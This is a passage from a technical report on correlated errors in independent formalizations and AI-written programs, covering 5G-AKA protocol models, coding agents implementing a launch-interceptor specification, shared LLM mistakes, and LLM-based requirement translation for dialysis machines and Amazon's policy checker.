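According to Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, version 15.1.0, published that June, still allowed an insecure implementation. In a later version of the standard, the authentication server receives its data in a "Get Response", according to 3GPP's *3 Definitions and abbreviations*. A service built on requests and responses would normally match each response to its request, but it is unclear whether 3GPP ever made this an explicit security requirement.

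The mistake was also old. In 2012, Joe-Kai Tsay and Stig Mjølsnes had described a very similar attack on the channel between the networks in 3G and 4G. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild say none of 3GPP's replies to them mentioned the earlier attack.

### Comparing models with different levels of detail

Nobody checked whether the two models are equivalent, and doing so would not have been straightforward, because one contains messages that the other does not represent. A fair comparison would first hide everything that happens inside the home network in the four-party model. Both models would also have to follow the same version of the standard, and the counter recovery would have to be added to one or removed from the other.

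The one difference remaining after that would be that the home network can answer a request about Alice with a key made from B's secret in the four-party model but not in the three-party model. The people who wrote the standard would surely say, if they saw this example, that it must never happen.

In the badge example at the start of this report, a verdict like that was enough to show that a formalization was wrong, but it isn't enough here. The three-party model describes what the home network is supposed to do, while the four-party model describes what the standard's text permits it to do. Both models are defensible, and the text needs to change. If the organizers of a comparison assumed that one of the formalizers had made a mistake, they might "correct" the four-party model and lose its most useful result.

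This is a reason to have one formalizer work in finer detail than another. Doing so also produces more differences to sort through, many of which will only reflect what each formalizer chose to leave out.

### Assumptions that both teams kept

Until one team split the home network in two, modelers shared the assumption that it could be treated as a single party. Two of the early three-party models would both have ruled out the home network confusing its own sessions. Basin and colleagues had criticized older models for merging the serving network with the home network, which made those models too simple to reveal the attacks they found with their own model. The same criticism applies to their model, which merges the parts of the home network. It may also apply to the four-party model, since both teams treat the phone and its SIM card as one party.

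Later work does not seem to have overturned any assumption that both models made. Researchers have since reported another attack on the privacy of 5G-AKA, but Cremers and Dehnel-Wild did not analyse privacy.

However, one assumption that both teams made looks doubtful. They assumed that the channel between the networks provides both confidentiality and integrity, but the standard asked for "confidentiality and/or integrity". Read literally, that phrase also allows a channel that prevents tampering but lets an eavesdropper read everything. The standard may settle this elsewhere, because the quoted passage covers only the parts of messages that it identifies. But Cremers and Dehnel-Wild, who had spoken to a large carrier, believed that companies often use little or no encryption inside their own networks.

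They tested this possibility separately, by modelling a stronger attacker than the standard assumes. Even with their fix for the session confusion, an attacker who could only read one of the two core channels broke six of the nine security properties they examined, including the secrecy of the anchor key. Comparing the two basic models would not have raised the question, because both teams had read "and/or" as "and".

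## AI-written programs from one specification

Coding agents have made the launch experiment easy to repeat, since nobody has to recruit dozens of programmers. A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets the model write files, run them and correct its mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to agents from several companies and tested the resulting programs much as Knight and Leveson had tested the students' programs.

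The agents' programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Almost all of these joint failures came from a single mistake, and the published figures are enough to calculate how many programs contained it.

### Sixteen programs with identical failures

Ron and colleagues ran 23 models in five harnesses, with each model in only one harness. Each model wrote one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The models ranged from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to much smaller ones. Every agent received the specification, fifteen sample inputs with their outputs, and a function for comparing numbers to six digits.

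Of 69 programs, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The 48 then ran on the same million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, whereas 115.36 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is 29.20 standard deviations.

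The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times for the students, but this comparison overstates the agents' independence. One bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for most of the expected overlap. Without it, independence would predict only about 31 joint failures. The figure of 429 also counts each input once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. Averaged over all pairs, the chance that a second program fails when the first has failed is about 15%, compared with 1.8% for the students.

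Among the 21 programs that failed at all, there are 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. These include 87 of the 158 pairs from different harnesses and 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages. Ron and colleagues don't list which programs shared which failures, but the following pattern reproduces their totals:

| Number of programs | Inputs on which each one failed |
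|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 16 | The same 419 |
| 1 | Those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | Those 419 and 10,050 others |
| 2 | The same 10 |
| 1 | About 435, none shared with any other program |

Eighteen of the 48 programs shared a fault that shows on 419 inputs. The fault appeared in programs from more than one company, but not from every company. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's harness, had any failures.

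### The wrong circle

The fault is in conditions 9 and 14. Both test whether three points, separated in the data by given numbers of other points, fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form an obtuse triangle, in which case the circle through all three is larger.

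Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1). The angle at (2, 1) is about 127 degrees. A circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) passes through the first two points and has the third inside it, and no smaller circle will do because the first two are 4 apart. The circle through all three points has its centre at (2, −1.5), and its radius is

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit. A program with the fault compares 2.5 with 2.2 and reports that the points don't fit, so it may treat the launch condition as met when it isn't. Flatter triangles give larger errors. If the third point is (2, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle still has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three points has a radius of about 20.

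The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, but at least two of them failed together on 419 inputs. These must be the 419 in the table, so the circle conditions account for about 98% of all joint failures.

Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points, so a program that uses the wrong circle there should sometimes fail too, but Ron and colleagues mention only a wrong formula for the radius in that condition. The masking effect that Bishop described may partly explain this, since widely spaced points form fewer sets of three that could hide the error.

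### How much of this is the specification's fault

Ron and colleagues write in their introduction that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. Their own analysis doesn't support this if a weakness means unclear wording. *Launch Interceptor Program*, a version of the specification adapted for C programmers, specifies three points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius. Whether three points fit in such a circle has a definite answer, and nothing in the sentence requires the circle to pass through them. The agents seem to have made the same mistake in reasoning about geometry, like the students who forgot the 180-degree case.

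The ambiguity they identify is in conditions 3 and 10, which ask whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε. The glossary allows the angle to be measured in either direction, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the result when numbers are compared to six digits. For example, if ε is 2.5 and the angle is 0.641591, the threshold π − ε is 0.641593. The two numbers differ in the sixth digit, so the condition holds. Measured the other way, the angle is 5.641594 and the threshold π + ε is 5.641593. Both round to 5.64159, so the condition doesn't hold.

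A program can therefore follow the glossary and still fail. This defect in the specification is more a false statement about arithmetic than an ambiguous sentence. It can explain at most 10 of the 429 joint failures, because the other 419 come from the circle conditions. Ron and colleagues found the resulting error in more than one program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, possibly the two that shared ten failures.

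The wording of Condition 7 may also have mattered. It refers to the distance of a point from "the line joining" two other points, and at least one program measured the distance from the segment between them instead of the infinite line. Ron and colleagues class this as an implementation error, but the phrase could easily mean the segment. Two formalizations might well both use the segment, although that reading added little or nothing to the joint failures here.

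Their conclusion is easier to defend if a passage that is merely hard also counts as a weakness. A note that the circle need not pass through the points would probably have prevented most of the joint failures, but a search for ambiguous sentences would not have shown that the note was needed. It would have been more useful to show the author an obtuse triangle and ask whether its corners fit in the circle.

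### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They take this to support Hatton's view that correlated versions can still be worth having.

Voting does reduce failures, but the average overstates the benefit for most groups. The worst program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other programs shared almost none of them, so the other two members of any group outvoted it. Without that program, the table's figures imply that voting reduces the mean only from about 173 to 123. On the 419 inputs that expose the circle fault, a single program fails with probability 37.5% and a majority of three with probability 31%. For the students' programs, voting among three cut failures by a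 factor of 19.

Comparing programs works better than voting here if somebody investigates the disagreements. Of the 1,128 possible pairs, 540 combine a program that has the circle fault with one that doesn't, and a sufficiently thorough comparison would expose the fault in every such pair. Both programs have the fault in 153 pairs, and neither does in 435. Two programs that agree about the circle are therefore wrong 26% of the time (153 out of 588), and three that agree are wrong 17% of the time.

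### Shared failures on clearly stated problems

The launch problem is a single specification, and each combination produced only one program for it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in five languages and with three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts in every setting. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

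The study used contest problems partly because their statements are precise and each problem has only one correct behaviour. Six problems that allowed several valid outputs were excluded. Ambiguity is therefore unlikely to have caused the shared failures, although the models may still have misread some clear statements.

To measure the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues divide the improvement it achieved by the improvement it would have achieved if the failures had been independent:

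effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of one program).

Here a program or a group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Grouping five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44, so independent failures would have raised average reliability to about 0.95. With three programs, the effectiveness was 0.43.

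| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helps most, and changing the prompt hardly helps. Even so, no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair reached 0.97.

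Some of the measured dependence comes from the method, which treats all tests as equally hard, so ordinary variation in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, also appears as lost effectiveness. The result may also understate dependence, because Nogueira and colleagues had dropped 824 problems on which too many programs failed, and shared errors may be even more common on such problems.

They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem requires checking whether values on a grid are connected. The 34 partly correct programs for it had 16 patterns of failure, but most relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. As with the students' straight-line fault, comparing the programs would usually have revealed a disagreement. On other problems, many programs failed on the same inputs because they were too slow or ran out of memory.

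### Wrong answers that match

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how common matching errors are, which a comparison misses. They calculated, from existing answers to multiple-choice questions, how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give a third. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards.

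For legal questions the figure may be higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so a rule that sent every disagreement to a lawyer would have missed very few errors, but it would have consulted the lawyer often.

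Unanimity was less reliable in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which examined a panel of nine models. Of about 1,000 items, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would be expected to fool all nine. 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts would have been wrong if the models had agreed on the same wrong answer for each of those 51 items.

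### Whether better models share fewer mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with three wrong options per question, their regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will agree 74% of the time when both are wrong.

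Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right with probability 0.64 and would choose the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, so the expected agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

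Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains much of the trend.

Nogueira and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the stronger models in their study failed in ways less similar to other models. But they also compared strong models with weak ones, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. Multiple-choice questions also supply tempting wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many more ways.

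*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a newer study, fits the idea that models of similar ability share the most errors. In it, models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open models.

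Despite that low correlation, a small model isn't a very good check on a large one. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, so one of them would still repeat roughly 43% of a leading model's errors. It would also raise many false alarms.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the overlap in accurate models' errors. Suppose that 3% of the reference answers are wrong, that two models give the true answer on all of these, and that each model errs independently on 5% of the rest. Each will seem to err on about 8% of the items, and the two will seem to err together about five times as often as independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues showed that random errors in the key make little difference for the small models, but the effect should be greater for models that are nearly always right.

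### From programs to formulas

A formalizer can avoid some of these errors because a formula only has to state a condition, while a program has to compute whether it holds. For the circle conditions, a formalizer can write that no point lies within the given radius of all three data points. This is correct for every triangle and doesn't require knowing which circle is smallest. A formalizer who instead writes a formula for the radius can make the same mistake as the agents. Slow algorithms and lack of memory don't arise in a formula.

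Each program with the circle fault had only about an 8% chance of failing at least one of the 200 acceptance cases. A solver that compared a faulty formula with a correct one would instead search directly for an obtuse triangle.

The results on model choice probably carry over to formalization. Two runs of one model are a poor substitute for two formalizers, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to make up for that. Models from different companies are better, though their agreement is still much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Nogueira and colleagues varied only the programming language, so their experiment doesn't show whether writing in different logics would help.

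All of these tasks had an answer key, and the text usually contained what a careful reader needed to find the answer. The agents in the launch experiment also had fifteen worked examples, which they could use to correct a misreading before they finished. A formalizer given only an ambiguous sentence has neither the information needed to settle its meaning nor examples to check against.

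## Repeated machine translation of one requirement: dialysis machines and Amazon's policy checker

A language model that formalizes the same requirement twice may write two formulas with different meanings, because it generates text partly at random. To look for ambiguity, some researchers have a model translate one sentence several times, check every pair of results for equivalence with a solver, and treat disagreement as a sign that the sentence has more than one reading. The method resembles Gause and Weinberg's poll, with formulas in place of cost estimates, but the solver also returns an example that distinguishes the two formulas whenever they disagree.

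### Sixty-four requirements for a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers built the method into a tool called VERIMED and tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, always with the same list of 85 variables, and a solver compared the results. The tool flagged 12 requirements (18.8%) because their five translations did not all have the same meaning.

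The same model then rewrote the flagged requirements. Its prompt included one formula for each meaning and an instruction to change the wording only as much as needed to make repeated translations agree. The tool translated each new wording five more times and sent it back for another rewrite if the translations still differed. Within five rounds, the translations agreed for each of the 64 requirements. The user can see and edit the final wording.

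Two of the flagged requirements set a limit for the machine's air detector:

- If the flow through the sensor is in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min, the air volume limit shall be 0.2 mL.
- If the flow is in the range of 200 to 400 mL/min, the limit shall be 0.3 mL.

Write f for the flow and L for the limit. A formalizer who includes the upper endpoint of the first range writes

(0 ≤ f AND f ≤ 200) IMPLIES L = 0.2.

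A formalizer who leaves it out writes

(0 ≤ f AND f < 200) IMPLIES L = 0.2.

The first formula is stricter, so no behaviour satisfies it and violates the second. The solver does find a behaviour that satisfies only the second, with a flow of exactly 200 and a limit of 0.3. The second formula allows this because its condition is false at 200. Hall and Eiers count four different meanings for each of the two sentences, the number that two uncertain endpoints would produce.

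The sentences also affect each other, and VERIMED's ambiguity check looks at them one at a time. At a flow of exactly 200, there are four possible combinations:

| First range includes 200 | Second range includes 200 | Limit at exactly 200 mL/min |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.2 mL |
| No | Yes | 0.3 mL |
| Yes | Yes | Both 0.2 and 0.3, which is impossible |
| No | No | None |

If every translation had included both endpoints of both ranges, the translations of each sentence would have agreed, and the tool would have flagged neither sentence. Yet the two formulas together would have ruled out a flow of exactly 200. VERIMED also checks that the requirements are consistent, but that check only tests whether at least one state satisfies all of them, and a state with a flow of 100 would. Asking the solver for a permitted state with a flow of 200 would reveal the problem.

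The rewritten requirements put 200 in the first range, so the limit at 200 is 0.2 mL. This is the more cautious choice because the detector reacts to less air. It may well be what the author wanted, but the choice came from the model.

### What else the rewriting changed

The rewriting loop stops when the translations agree, even if they agree on the wrong reading of the requirement. Comparing the original requirements with the rewritten ones shows that some lost part of their meaning.

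One original requirement is that a pump doses anticoagulant, which prevents clotting, "at the set rate or set volume during treatment". The new version requires "exactly the set rate" and doesn't mention volume, so a machine that correctly doses by volume would violate it. The new version also applies only while "anti-coagulant delivery is active and not stopped". If the pump stops in the middle of treatment, the original wording suggests that something is wrong, but the new version no longer applies. Another requirement might cover this case.

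A second requirement specifies what the machine must do when one of its pumps runs backwards during the initiation phase. After this, in a separate sentence, is a limit on the backward volume, which "shall not exceed 400 mL". The rewritten version makes this limit one of three responses to the pump running backwards in that phase. A reader of the original could reasonably take it as a limit that always applies.

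Other changes seem to come from the logic. VERIMED describes one moment at a time and can't express that one event happens before another, a limitation Hall and Eiers acknowledge. The original requirement said that the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" after a certain confirmation, but the rewritten English says it cannot be "started or kept running". A logic without time can't distinguish starting a pump from keeping it running. Under the original requirement, a pump already running at the moment of confirmation may keep running, but under the new one it may not.

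Some disagreements had causes other than ambiguous text. In one flagged requirement, the only real change was from "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode", which an engineer would hardly see as different. The original phrase may have matched more than one variable on the list. If so, the requirement was clear and the fault was in the vocabulary.

The user could catch all of these changes during review, but Hall and Eiers don't report that anyone compared the 12 new requirements with the author's intentions. They say the method doesn't directly measure faithfulness to the original intent. A user who sees only a polished sentence may also approve it too readily. It would be safer to show the user the distinguishing example before the model rewrites anything.

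*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes a tool, Monty, that works this way. It picks two likely formalizations of a statement about a Java program, finds a case where they give different results, and asks the programmer what should happen in that case. One example is the statement that after an element is inserted into a list at a valid position, the value at that position will be the inserted element. Two candidate formulas differ only when the inserted element is "null", Java's marker for a missing value, so Monty asks about that case. In the experiments, a program that knew the correct formula answered the questions, but a real programmer would sometimes be unsure or wrong. Both candidates also come from a language model, so the programmer can't choose a reading that the model didn't produce.

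### Agreement on a doubtful reading

Translating a requirement five times with one model is more like asking one person five times than asking five people. If the model produces the same wrong reading 95% of the time, all five translations will share it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. Agreement therefore shows that the model translates the sentence consistently, which it can do even when the sentence is ambiguous.

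The dialysis requirements seem to contain an example. One of them says that the conductivity parameter of the dialysis fluid "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". Another says that when the conductivity goes beyond permissible limits, the machine enters bypass mode, which keeps the fluid away from the dialyzer. The first requirement did not produce a disagreement, but a separate check in VERIMED found that it makes the second redundant in the formal model. The formalization evidently treats "must be within" as a statement about the fluid itself, so the conductivity can never leave the range and the machine never needs to respond.

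The sentence seems more likely to restrict the values an operator may set, or the values the machine should aim for. The second requirement exists because real fluid can drift outside the range, and the reading shared by the five translations makes a safety response pointless.

A misreading like this can lead directly to false assurance. To check a proposed answer about what the machine should do, VERIMED combines the formal requirements M with a scenario s and the negation of the answer a. It accepts the answer if no state satisfies

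M AND s AND NOT a.

If the conductivity is 18 in scenario s but M caps the conductivity at 16, then M AND s is impossible, and so is the whole formula, whatever a is. The solver would therefore accept both "the machine enters bypass mode" and "the machine does not enter bypass mode". Checking first that the scenario is possible under M would prevent this.

Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again. Checking for redundancy revealed a doubtful reading that comparing translations had missed, because it tested how one requirement affects another. It also revealed a similar problem with a requirement about low venous pressure, where another requirement ruled out the condition that should trigger an alarm.

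The requirement that the fluid's temperature "must be within 33 to 40°C" is worded almost exactly like the one for conductivity, but this time the translations disagreed and the tool flagged it. The rewritten version says that the temperature "setting" must be within the range "inclusive". The wording doesn't explain why the five translations agreed about conductivity but not temperature. Chance might explain it. If one translation in ten produces a second reading, there is only a 41% chance that the reading will appear among five translations.

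Another test that Hall and Eiers use has a similar weakness. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett describe it in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English. If the two formulas are equivalent, Amrollahi and colleagues count this as evidence that the first was faithful. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. The test can catch errors that a model makes at random. But if the first formula contains a misreading, an accurate English translation will contain it too, and so will the second formula. For the badge requirement in the first section, the override reading translates back as "a valid badge and a closed door, or an administrator", which leads to the override reading again.

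### Figures that do not fit together

Hall and Eiers report that 44.0% of all pairs of translations agreed before rewriting. This can't be right if every requirement had five translations. Each requirement would then have ten pairs, 640 in all. The 52 unflagged requirements would contribute 520 agreeing pairs, so at least 81% of all pairs would agree.

Other published numbers suggest that some requirements were translated more than five times. The anticoagulant requirement produced 14 meanings and two others produced six each, but five translations can produce at most five. The 14 doesn't seem to be a misprint, because the reported average of 1.59 meanings per requirement is correct only if it is included. The confidence interval around the 44.0% (41.7% to 46.3%) also fits a sample of about 1,800 pairs, whereas the interval reported after rewriting fits 640.

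One possible explanation is that the 44.0% covers only the 12 flagged requirements, with more translations of each. Eighteen translations of each, for example, would give 1,836 pairs. But Hall and Eiers don't describe anything like this.

The discrepancy affects the main result if there were fewer translations after rewriting than before. A reading that appears in a tenth of translations has an 85% chance of appearing at least once in 18 translations, but only a 41% chance in five. Some of the drop from 12 flagged requirements to zero could then be due to the smaller number of translations.

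Comparing the model's translations with human ones would help show what the method misses. Experts in formal methods have formalized the same dialysis case study by hand in at least three notations: Circus, Event-B and Abstract State Machines. Hall and Eiers mention this work but don't compare the ambiguities the experts noticed with those VERIMED flagged. If the experts had trouble with a sentence that the model translated the same way five times, the model may be misreading it consistently.

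*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that guides several generators towards a common formula by showing them how their candidates differ. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered sets of sentences with known translations, so convergence can lead to the right formula when a sentence has a clear meaning. But the researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so the results are weak evidence of how the system handles ambiguous sentences. On driving laws, the main limitation was a gap in the vocabulary available for the formulas, which every generator would share.

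### Three translators in Amazon's policy checker

Amazon sells a service that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from a policy a company uploads, such as its rules on refunds. The service compares translations before each verdict. In its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) explained the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give more detail in a later version with the same title.

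The service uses a language model once to translate the policy into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. Then, whenever the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into a premise P and a conclusion C. For example, P might be that an employee works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and C that the employee can take parental leave. A solver then checks whether C follows from P and the policy.

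Each pair of P and C gets a confidence score:

confidence = (number of translations that imply "if P then C" without implying that P is false) / (number of translations).

This is a weaker test than equivalence. Suppose one translator leaves out the 18 months and writes "if the employee works full-time, the employee can take leave". That implies the longer statement that the other two translators wrote, so the longer statement scores 3/3. But the longer statement doesn't imply the shorter one, which scores only 1/3.

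The user sets a threshold for the score (3/3 by default). According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, if any translation falls below the threshold, the service reports that the text is ambiguous and shows up to two competing interpretations, with scenarios that show how they differ. In the example, it would report an ambiguity because of the shorter statement. At the default threshold, every translator's statements must follow from those of the other two, which nearly requires the translations to be equivalent. With a lower threshold, the service gives more verdicts but accepts more wrong translations.

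AWS says that only the solver's part is mathematically sound and that the translation may contain errors. The "guarantees" in the announcement therefore depend on the translation being right.

### What the agreement gained and what it cost

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, running each pair three times for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the formal policies by hand.

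| | One translation | At least 2 of 3 agree | All 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Other answers wrongly approved, out of 558 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A service that never approved anything would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards refusing to decide. They chose it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But someone who has just received an approval wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. When all three translations agreed, about one in 18 approvals was wrong.

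Requiring three translations to agree raised the share of valid answers that the service failed to approve from 72%, with a single translation, to 85%. It prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones, or almost nine for each error avoided. An and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable in regulated industries, because the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the customer to a person.

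Requiring agreement cut approvals from 344 to 179 and wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Discarding the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially since the same questions appear three times. On these figures, most of the reduction in wrong approvals came from approving less, and there is only weak evidence that the translations on which all three models agreed were more often correct.

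This may be unfair to the method, because some of the wrong approvals could come from errors in the formal policy, which agreement about the question and answer can't remove. An and colleagues don't break down the causes of the last ten, so we don't know how many were misreadings shared by all three translators. The number matters because no other translation errors can get past the default threshold.

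Correcting the policy by hand seemed to help in a small case study of an airline's refund rules. Before the corrections, the service approved 11 of 44 valid answers and two of 18 invalid ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the invalid ones. The corrections took several hours, and the people making them had seen some of the test questions.

An and colleagues found an ambiguity in the rule on delays, under which passengers "may be entitled for a refund" if their flight leaves at least five hours late. It isn't clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. Using three translators for a chatbot's answer wouldn't reveal this ambiguity, because they all work with a formal policy that has already settled the question.

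### A park ticket for $35.40

The example An and colleagues use to explain their service seems to have the same problem. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, with a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credit at 60 cents on the dollar, in blocks of five, to pay for up to half of the admission, but doing so caps their discount at 25%. Under the policy, a 10% tax "applies to the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

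Without credit, admission costs 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credit, it costs 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, so the visitor can get in. An and colleagues report that two Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

But this calculation assumes that the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If it applies to the $38.125 price of admission, the tax is $3.81 and the total is $35.94, which is more than the visitor has, so the chatbot's answer is correct. "Final expense" could mean either amount, and the park presumably knows which it meant. In An and colleagues' example, all three translations of the question and answer were identical and scored 1.0, but that score doesn't measure whether the tax rule was interpreted correctly.

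The policy's vocabulary also limits what the translators can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might approve the claim. AWS expects the service to list the fake note as untranslated and advises customers to treat such lists as a warning. The list is a useful safeguard because it shows an omission even when all the translators agree.

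Like VERIMED, Amazon's service can feed its results back to a language model, but the model revises the chatbot's answer rather than the policy. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, 14 questions couldn't be answered from the source text. The service approved an answer to one of them, while three of the other four methods approved answers to all 14.

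### Deriving the readings from grammar

Comparing translations reveals a reading only if at least one translation contains it. Another approach derives the possible readings of a sentence from its grammar, including any that a language model never produces.

Clark and Katz (2026) do this in *FOL-Proof*. Their tool analyses a sentence with a large English grammar that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar can produce several structures, and for each one the tool lists the possible orders in which words such as "every", "some" and "not" apply. It then turns each reading that it supports into a formula without using a language model. A solver checks whether a language model's formula is equivalent to any of these. The tool certifies the formula if there is a match, rejects it if it has examined every reading it supports and found none, and otherwise declines to decide.

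Take the sentence "Some operator approves every shutdown". On one reading, there is a single operator who approves all the shutdowns:

there is an operator x such that, for every shutdown y, x approves y.

On the other, each shutdown needs an operator's approval, but it can be a different operator each time:

for every shutdown y, there is an operator x such that x approves y.

If two operators approve one shutdown each, they satisfy the second reading but not the first. If a language model always chose the first reading, five or fifty translations would agree and the ambiguity would stay hidden. The grammar lists both readings, so a solver could compare them and produce the example that distinguishes them. In principle, a grammar could also list both readings of the badge requirement, because they differ only in how "and" and "or" group the conditions.

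Clark and Katz use their tool to certify formulas, however, not to find ambiguities. It certifies any formula that matches a reading on the list, even a reading that the author didn't mean. If two formalizers shared a misreading that the grammar allowed, both would receive certificates. To catch the misreading, the tool would have to show the author the readings that neither formalizer chose.

Some of those readings would waste the author's time because speakers don't normally intend them. For example, the grammar allows "Some sensor is not working" to mean that no sensor is working. In Clark and Katz's test of 3,000 translations, their tool certified ten formulas that disagreed with the answer key. Five of them expressed unlikely readings of this kind. The other five came from sentences like the one about the operator, where both readings are reasonable but the answer key had only one.

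On that test, the tool matched the answer key 99.7% of the time. In a related test with 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered formulas, it classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model used as a judge accepted half of the altered formulas. A majority vote of three models accepted 73% of them, so the judges often made the same mistake. These models were small, and stronger ones would probably do better.

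The near-perfect results come from fairly simple, controlled English. Clark and Katz also adapted the tool to each benchmark's conventions, with help from a language model. Even so, on one benchmark the tool gave no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas. When Clark and Katz required certificates for every statement in a reasoning problem, all the answers were correct, but the tool could answer only 25.5% to 70.2% of the problems, depending on the benchmark.

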